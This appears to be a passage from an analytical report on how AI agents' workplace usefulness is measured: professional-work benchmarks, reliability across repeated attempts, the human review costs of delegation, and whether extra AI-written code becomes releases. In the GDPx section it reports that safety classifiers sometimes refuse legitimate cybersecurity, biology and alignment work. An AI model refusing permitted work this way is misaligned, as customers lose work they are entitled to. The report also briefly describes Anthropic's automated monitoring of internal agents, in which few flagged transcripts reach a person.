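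The models did best on coding and data analysis and worst where they had to infer a standard from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one for the same task. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The lack of acceptable work in 11 tasks is not conclusive. If the tasks were independent, a model that produced acceptable work 20% of the time would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time. The tasks also come from one research institute, which sets the standard for its own jobs, and its staff may be strict about work that could replace them. However, six models got the same result, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

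Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can now produce an acceptable one in a single try most of the time. If the chart were counted as a twelfth task, about 8% of the tasks would have passed. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If Epoch drops every task that AI masters, the average score could stay at 65% for years while Epoch hands over more of its work to AI. A list of the tasks dropped so far would be at least as informative as the average.

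The chart also shows that people may start handing a task to AI before it can do the task with perfect reliability. Presumably it helps that they can see within seconds whether a chart is good.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November follow-up. By then the best ECI score had risen five points, though Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a change in the index's statistical method on 4 November, between the two readings. Even without that change, a verdict of "not yet" wouldn't show how much closer the new models came.

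### Other tests of professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, has the most optimistic results. Experts devised 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or answering a question about a pension plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14% by February 2026.

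In the same month, the best RLI rate was 4%. Both benchmarks count AI work that people judge at least as good as a professional's, so the scoring rule explains little of that 70-point difference. The tasks explain more of it, since GDPval mostly involves producing text, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI projects often need several pieces of specialised software. An expert's preference is also a weaker standard than a client's acceptance, because an expert can prefer one of two reports even when a client would reject both.

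Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web, which is also a problem because about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed. For example, one task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a model can now look up what happened.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's report on OpenAI's launch, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. Without the actual scores, an employer can't tell what this gain means, because a rise from 4% to 10% would call for a different decision than a rise from 84% to 90%.

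Ratings on AA-Briefcase, a test of business tasks from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, similarly don't show whether a model's work would be acceptable to an employer. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 1662 for Fable 5.1 and 1562 for GPT-6 Astra. If these ratings work like the RLI's, Fable 5.1 would win about 64% of direct comparisons. Manus had almost exactly the same advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the RLI when both were failing nearly every task.

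OpenAI's reported 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam is also based on different sets of tasks for the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra's result covers all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had stepped in. The real lead could be larger or smaller, depending on how hard those nine were.

The newest benchmark is GDPx from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark covers fields where expensive models are most likely to be worth the money, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GDPx therefore tests high-value specialist work and is a poor guide to paid work in general. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark launched on 1 November.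 By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Those scores include refusals. Developers add safety classifiers, programs meant to block dangerous requests, and these sometimes stop legitimate work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. For a customer, a refusal is a failure like any other. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where GDPx normally gives none. Because it makes both changes at once, we can't tell from the two rankings how much refusals lower the scores.

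Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page describes a test of tax work with 50 assignments spread over 1,789 files. Agents must also spot issues that the client may have missed. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric, a standard between full acceptance and partial credit. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time.

| Benchmark and maker | Tasks | Grader and scoring rule | Latest best score |
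|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI) | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | People; must be at least as good as the professional's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports (Epoch AI) | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | Epoch's rubric; partial credit | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
| GDPval (OpenAI) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Experts; win or tie against a professional | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
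| GDPval v2 (OpenAI) | Longer projects in consulting, finance and design | OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase (Artificial Analysis) | Business tasks for agents | A rating, not a percentage | 1662, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 multi-step professional assignments | Partial credit | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
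| GDPx (SemiAnalysis) | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | No partial credit in law and finance | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax (Surge AI) | 50 tax assignments | At least 95% of the rubric | 10.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

The scores in the last column range from 10.8% to 74%, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking the benchmarks, because each benchmark's makers decide how hard its tasks are. Brand and Burnham note that Mercor used AI models to make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, its benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. The best score on APEX-Agents in February was 30%. Changes in scores on a single benchmark are more informative than the scores themselves, provided the tasks, harness and grading stay the same.

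Most of the benchmark makers also have something to sell. OpenAI benefits when its models score well on tests that it designed. Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI sell expert work and training data to AI developers, so a hard test that every model fails is good advertising for them. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its research and relied on 14 outside data companies for GDPx's tasks. This doesn't make the results false, but AI developers gain from high scores and data sellers from low ones, which is a good reason to follow benchmarks from both.

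### What a high score would leave out

Brand and Burnham reviewed three benchmarks, GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents, and argued that their tasks are too self-contained. That objection would hold even if a model scored 100% on all three. Each task ends with a single delivery, whereas real clients often work out what they want by reacting to drafts.

The benchmarks also make the work environment too simple. GDPval and the RLI provide only the files needed for the job. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer but not for an employee, who has to find the right version of a document among several and know which company policy applies. APEX-Agents deliberately adds duplicate files and abandoned projects, but Brand and Burnham can't say how well this imitates a real office. None of the three benchmarks includes a firm's wider strategy or habits, and removing confidential details from the files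 may simplify them further.

They expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs in roughly the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them over and checking the results. That is a large practical benefit, though it falls short of automating an occupation, and progress on these benchmarks should track it reasonably well.

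The tasks may not need to be realistic in every respect, because firms can reorganise their work so that more of it arrives as clear, self-contained requests, much as factories rearranged production around machines. If firms do this, the same benchmarks will become a better guide to usefulness even if the models don't change. However, someone still has to write the requests, and the cost should include that person's time.

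### Why usefulness can jump

Strict scoring can turn steady improvement into something that looks sudden. Let p be the chance that an AI system meets any one requirement of a job, and n the number of requirements. If it meets or misses each one independently, then

chance of fully acceptable work = p^n

The table uses a job with 20 requirements. As in the earlier example, it assumes that the job takes a person an hour and that briefing the AI and checking its work takes 15 minutes.

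| Requirements met | Fully acceptable work | Average minutes saved per job |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% | −15 |
| 75% | 0.3% | −15 |
| 85% | 4% | −13 |
| 95% | 36% | 7 |

The rubric score rises by ten points at each step, but almost none of the work is acceptable until the last step, when more than a third is. At 65%, 75% and 85%, a firm loses time by using the AI, so it has no reason to hand over the job. The AI starts to save time at about 93%. At 99%, more than four-fifths of the work would be acceptable, and the firm would save 34 minutes each time it handed over a job. Someone who saw only the firm's productivity figures might conclude that AI had made no progress for years and then suddenly improved.

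Mistakes often come in groups. A model that misreads the brief may miss ten requirements at once and do the next job perfectly, like system B in the opening example. When mistakes cluster this way, acceptable work is more common at the same rubric score, and the curve is less steep. Epoch's October results look more like system A's, with plenty of partial credit and no acceptable work.

The effect may also account for part of the RLI's recent rise. The best rate grew about five times as fast between February and July 2026 as between October and February in percentage points, but only about twice as fast in log-odds. The new harness and critic arrived during the later period, and the earlier gain was only four projects. So the RLI is good evidence that models can now complete several times as much of this work as in 2025, but weak evidence that their underlying ability has accelerated.

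Different jobs have different thresholds for when AI becomes useful, so its benefits across the economy needn't jump even if they do for individual tasks. At Epoch, AI is now good enough to make basic charts but not to design research. AI should bring benefits earlier and more gradually in jobs where a flawed draft is easy to fix than in jobs where one error ruins the result, as a wrong figure does in a tax return.

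Benchmark makers could make such jumps easier to anticipate by publishing the share of outputs that meet at least 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the requirements, instead of a single average. A rapid rise in acceptance might be close if many outputs had moved from 80% to 95% while almost none reached 100%, but probably not if the average had risen only because models went from 40% to 60% on their worst work.

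## How reliable are AI agents, and how much human time do they need?

An agent that prepared a firm's invoices correctly this week may get them wrong next week, and an acceptance rate doesn't show how likely that is. Reliability here means success on every repeated attempt at the same task. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

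pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task. Its pass@5, which requires only one success in five attempts, is 99.999%.

| Success on one attempt | Five successes in a row | A year of weekly tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 77% | 7% |
| 99% | 95% | 59% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising an agent's success rate from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to an ordinary benchmark score, but it matters far more to someone who wants to stop checking the work. An agent that does a weekly task with 90% reliability will almost certainly fail at least once in a year, while one with 99% reliability will more likely than not have no failures.

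An average score isn't enough to calculate pass^5, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that averages 90% on 100 tasks has a pass^5 of 59% if it has a 90% chance of solving each one, but 90% if it always solves the same 90 and always fails the other ten. The second pattern is easier to work with once users have learned which ten tasks to do themselves. Random errors are easier to detect, though, because many of them show up when the agent is run twice and the answers are compared, while a mistake it makes every time does not.

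AA-AnalystAgent is one of the few benchmarks that report how often a model succeeds on every attempt. Artificial Analysis uses it to ask models questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's figures, which IBTimes UK published, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model got each question either always or never right, and 91% if it had the same chance on every question. Measuring whether reliability is improving would require the same figure for older models.

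### What the 80% time horizon adds

People often use METR's time horizons as a guide to reliability, because METR reports an 80% horizon as well as a 50% one. On METR's fitted curve, the ratio between the two depends only on β, the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.39/β)

A ratio near 1 means that the model goes from usually succeeding to usually failing within a narrow range of task lengths. A large ratio means that its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the tasks it can do fairly dependably are much shorter than those it can do half the time.

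| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The ratio seems to have halved, but the comparison is uncertain because the figure for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is only a lower bound. If the true value were 33 hours, its ratio would be the same as Opus 4.5's. That is quite possible, given how wide METR's interval was for Claude Opus 4.6. METR also changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, which can change the slope of the curve even for the same model. To establish a trend, METR would need to run both models, and preferably several in between, on the same tasks.

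The 80% horizon is still the better figure to follow for the newest models, because three hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, while 16 hours is at the edge of what METR considers measurable.

Neither horizon measures success on repeated attempts, though. A model at its 80% horizon may solve the same four tasks in five every time, or it may have an 80% chance on each attempt, in which case it would succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time. The curve also can't be reliably extended to the success rates that most firms want. The formula would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but a few faulty tasks can ruin an estimate so close to 100%. Even as a rough figure, it shows that an 80% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right almost every time.

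### Have agents become more consistent?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured repeated attempts directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

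Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. For a task with success rate p, they define consistency as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average it over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Five attempts are also rather few. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

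Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Most models handled broken tools and rearranged data well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, which is the variation customers are most likely to introduce.

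Newer models, especially Claude, are better at estimating their overall success rate. When they report 80% confidence, they tend to be right about 80% of the time. But a user with limited time needs to know which answers to check. Newer models were generally better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent did worse. The newest models also broke the airline's rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

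The flat trend is partly due to how the researchers built their overall score. Resistance to tool failures and format changes makes up two-ninths of it, and most models were already near the maximum on both. That can't explain the low consistency, which had plenty of room to rise. The study is good evidence that consistency lagged behind accuracy up to the spring of 2026, although 26 airline tasks are a small sample and each benchmark used only one harness. It stops at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, before the Fable and Astra models, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

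Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. A person can make up for the missing reliability by checking the agent's work, but their time costs money.

### When is it worth handing over a task?

Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, r the cost of running the AI system, v the cost of reviewing its output and *a* the acceptance rate. Suppose a person does the task from scratch whenever the reviewer rejects the output. Trying the AI first then costs r + v + (1 − a)H on average, which is less than H when

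a > (r + v) / H

If a task takes a person four hours at $60 an hour, H is $240. If each AI run costs $10 and each review takes half an hour, or $30, the AI pays for itself once the acceptance rate exceeds 40/240, or 17%. At that rate, each accepted result takes six attempts on average, with $60 in running costs and three hours of review at $180, for a total of $240.

So an agent can fail most of the time and still be worth using if its work is quick to check. If the review took two hours instead of half an hour, the required success rate would rise to 54%. Short tasks are often less suited to agents than long ones. If a 15-minute task costs $1 to run and takes ten minutes to check, the agent has to be right 73% of the time to be worth using.

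The rule also gives the most a client can spend on a project without losing money. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and the average project had cost $600. At those averages, a client saves money only if the run and the review together cost less than $95. The budget for the run alone was up to $150. Clients would choose which projects to delegate, however, and could do better by giving the agent only the kinds of work it is good at.

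All this assumes that reviewers catch every bad output. Suppose instead that they miss a share *m* of the bad outputs, and that each one they miss costs D to put right later. The condition becomes

a > 1 − (H − r − v) / ((1 − m)H + mD)

The table applies it to the four-hour task, with reviewers who miss one bad output in ten.

| Cost of each missed error | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---|
| None missed | 17% |
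| $1,000 | 37% |
| $5,000 | 72% |
| $10,000 | 84% |

An agent working on a tax return or a contract may therefore have to be right most of the time, even if somebody reads everything it writes. Thorough review lowers *m* but raises *v*. If newer models' mistakes are harder to spot, as they were for the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, *m* may rise along with the acceptance rate.

Like the earlier formula for time saved, the rule gives rejected drafts no value. It also assumes that the person always does the job properly. Human work gets rejected too, so this assumption may make AI look worse than it is.

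### Trials that measured people's time

Few firms know their own values for these quantities, so the most convincing evidence comes from trials that time people with and without AI. In its 2025 trial, METR decided at random for each task whether experienced developers could use AI, and found that they took 19% longer with it. Lobentanzer reports that even afterwards the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%, which were both further off than the developers' own forecasts.

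The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the tools dated from early 2025. The mistaken estimates may persist, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging how long something took. METR (2026) raised this problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the wording, and partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

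METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and mostly new participants, and described the results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits needed an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, the results are consistent with AI making no difference, since both intervals include zero.

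Selection effects badly weakened METR's trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. AI presumably saves the most time on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data only weak evidence of how much. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI tools get more useful, because participants have to agree to work without them.

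AI tools can also shift work to another part of the day. Lobentanzer describes a study of 99 medical staff who used the DAX scribe. Their documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but they spent significantly more time on electronic records after hours. A study that covered only working hours would have missed that increase.

Average gains also hide differences between workers. In a study of 5,172 customer-support workers that Lobentanzer cites, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, mostly by helping less experienced staff. The most experienced gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. METR's first trial tested experts working on code they knew well. They had the least to gain, so even in 2025 the results were a poor guide to how much AI would help a beginner.

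### How much help do OpenAI's agents need?

AI companies have the most detailed records of how people use agents on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers its own research organisation. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group needed at least one human intervention.

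An agent that needs human intervention can still save time. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent during a six-hour task saves most of the day, but one who has to watch it all afternoon in case something goes wrong saves little, even if both intervene only once. Counting interventions therefore shows that agents can't yet work alone on such tasks, but doesn't measure how much human time they need.

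OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This figure measures how long agents run, so it includes time when they make no progress. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If a researcher cost $300 an hour (an invented figure), the agents would have to save more than two hours a day to justify that price, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. Researchers who use that much AI probably find it useful, but they could be mistaken, as the developers in METR's study were when they thought their tools were saving time.

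The futurist Ramez Naam took a gloomier view of the same data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Counting only successes without human help, he found that OpenAI's agents completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their 80% time horizon averaged roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year and was about the same in July. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, or 12 times as long.

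His November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google, and gives horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam now describes slow growth from June to October, so the claim that the horizon is flat applies only to roughly the first half of the year. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates for current models are 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's.

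Part of that difference comes from how METR measures time. Its task lengths are the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are such experts. If the time estimates for their tasks assume an expert's speed, a tenfold correction would reduce the differences to factors of about three and four.

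The horizon is also sensitive to small scoring errors. On a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, success falls by only about seven points each time the task length doubles from the 80% horizon. A classifier so strict that it lowered measured success by seven points would therefore cut the estimated horizon roughly in half.

OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If they respond to a better agent by giving it vaguer or more difficult requests, its success rate can stay the same while it does more of their work. Grouping tasks by length corrects for longer tasks but not for vaguer ones. OpenAI could check for this effect by giving each new model the same set of past requests. Improvement in AI also changed which tasks were measured in METR's second trial, but there developers kept the most suitable tasks out of the sample rather than delegating harder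 ones.

### How much work does Claude lead?

Anthropic's figures seem to point the other way. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI to rate AI's role in the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

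"Leads" somewhat overstates the model's role, since a person still supervises the work. The index also has a threshold, so its rise doesn't show how much the model improved. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it up to that level. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't check the ratings, and no one has shown how closely the levels correspond to the human time a task needs.

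Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of what 26% could mean. If the work at AL4 had once taken 26% of people's time and now took none, the same staff could do at most

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as much. Since people still supervise, the real gain from this part of the work must be smaller. METR's November report on Anthropic estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, a good deal of the help must come from work that Claude doesn't lead. That is plausible, given how much of the work is at AL3.

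The 80% figure is a guess, and economists disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

Human time already limits some of the work done with AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. By contrast, monitoring agents for dangerous behaviour takes very little staff time. Mint reports that around 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and only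 about 50 of these reached a person. Most monitoring can be automated because serious incidents are rare, but people still have to judge whether code changes are good.

### Why the companies' figures seem to disagree

Anthropic, OpenAI and Naam could each count the same work differently. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a six-hour task in a single sentence, and the agent does nearly all of it but needs one correction. Anthropic could count this as work that Claude led. OpenAI would count it as a successful task that needed an intervention. Naam would leave it out of the unaided successes, which lowers the 80% horizon.

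The figures also have different denominators. Anthropic's 26% is a share of its research and development work, while OpenAI and Naam count tasks that people gave to agents. A company could double the share of work that agents lead by using them for more tasks, even if their success rate stayed the same. The two companies' agents and staff also differ, so part of the difference in the figures may be real.

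What a manager would want to know is how much human time goes into each usable result:

human time per accepted result = (briefing + interventions + review + repairs, over all attempts) / accepted results

The human time needed per accepted result should include time spent on failed attempts. If an agent attempts ten four-hour tasks, people spend 45 minutes on each attempt, and six of the results are acceptable, each accepted result takes 75 minutes of human time, compared with 240 by hand. If a newer model produces eight acceptable results, but people give it vaguer requests that need an hour each, the figure is still 75 minutes, even though the acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 80%.

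None of the companies' figures measures how much human time agents need, though OpenAI already records interventions and would mainly need to add how long they took. An outside check may also become easier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says six people from METR will be able to enter its offices and talk to its researchers much as employees do. They could time a random sample of tasks themselves, which would be more reliable than asking the people who did the tasks.

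## Does more AI output become more finished products?

The time people save on single tasks matters to customers only if more work gets finished. Software is the easiest place to check, because the work leaves a record at each stage. Developers write code, save it in batches called commits and propose changes in pull requests. After merging enough of these, they publish a new version, or release. People then have to use the software before it can raise anyone's productivity. If AI speeds up an early stage, the part of the gain that reaches a later one is

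pass-through = percentage gain at the later stage / percentage gain at the earlier stage

If developers write 100% more code and publish 20% more releases, the pass-through is 20%. A low pass-through suggests a bottleneck outside the model, such as too few people to review changes or too few customers. But it can also mean that the extra code wasn't worth much, so a low pass-through doesn't prove that the model is good enough.

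### How much of the code does AI write?

According to The Next Web, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code. Most outside estimates are far lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on over 30 million commits by 170,000 developers (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted public commits that Claude Code had signed (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). The exception comes from a software company that labels its own AI-written pull requests, studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026).

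| Share by AI | Of what | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Pull requests at one software company, April 2026 | The company's label, in He and colleagues |
| 80% | Anthropic's own code, 2026 | Anthropic |
| 29% | Python functions written in the US, 2025 | Classifier, Daniotti and colleagues |
| 17% | Pull requests at 224 organisations | Visible traces, *Comprehension Audits* |
| Over 5% | Commits in public GitHub repositories, early 2026 | Claude Code signatures only, Demirer and colleagues |

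These figures are compatible because they have different denominators and the last two miss AI code that developers submit under their own names. None of them measures a speed-up, though. If writing code takes 30% of a developer's time, an AI that does 80% of that writing without supervision frees 24% of the developer's time, enough for at most 32% more output.

### Where the gains fade

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records to determine when each one first used an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of its effect.

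The table shows the average gain from each of three generations of tools, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
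| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | not estimated | 30.5% |

The paper's best-known result, that AI raises coding activity by 180% and releases by 30%, comes from the last column. That column adds up estimates for partly different groups of developers, so no single group showed a 180% gain. The averages also give someone with one commit a week as much weight as someone with 20, and the least active developers gained the most. Weighting the published results by how much each group had been coding reduces the 180% to about 104%. But averaging doesn't explain the fading, because Demirer and colleagues find it at every level of activity.

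The release figures are the least certain. They cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and they range from 29% for Claude Code to almost zero for Codex. Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so the sum leaves out any releases they made possible.

The increase in releases was 28% as large as the increase in commits for autocomplete, and 19% as large for interactive agents. The agents, which are newer, added twice as many releases as autocomplete but three times as many commits, which would suggest that the gap between writing code and releasing it has grown. But the autocomplete figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

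To explain the fading, the researchers model software production as a series of stages, each combining the output of the previous stage with human work. If output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by

B = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

θ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily more of that input can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With 228% more lines of code, A is 3.28 and B is 1.55, so the formula predicts that developers will work on 55% more files. The measured increase was 51%. Applied four more times, the formula predicts 9% more releases.

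Even unlimited code would raise releases by at most 9.5% after all five steps, because the term with A^−3 disappears as A grows. Interactive agents have already raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later stages. The exact limit is unreliable because it comes from fitting two parameters to five numbers. It also assumes that people put no more effort into the later stages than before. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends changing this by using smaller teams, with more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software. If firms did this, releases could rise without any improvement in the models.

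The data cover only public repositories, so they miss most of the software that firms write for themselves. They also contain no direct measure of quality.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues used a mid-sized software company's private records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

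The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, which counts merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold. Some of this increase would have happened without AI. In their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, He et al. attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

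The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Bug fixes rose even faster, by a factor of 2.6, possibly because developers were repairing faults in AI-written code. The researchers had no records linking fixes to faults, but they found that developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work.

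The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same. That is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, but the steady rate of reversals is less reassuring because people were also checking less closely for faults. The number of reviewers rose by half while pull requests tripled, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. If both comparisons start in early 2025, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

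He and his colleagues call their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average because the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance, so a bank with decades of old code shouldn't expect its output to double. The study follows code only until it is merged, so it doesn't show whether customers got a better product or the company earned more.

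### More apps, but little more use

Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and another 560,000 in the first half of 2026, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026). The Information reports Sensor Tower's count for the first quarter of 2026 as 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier. That leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, up roughly 110% on a year earlier, so growth was speeding up.

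Downloads rose only 2% in the first half of 2026, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on the App Store and downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. Total use was flat or falling in all three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

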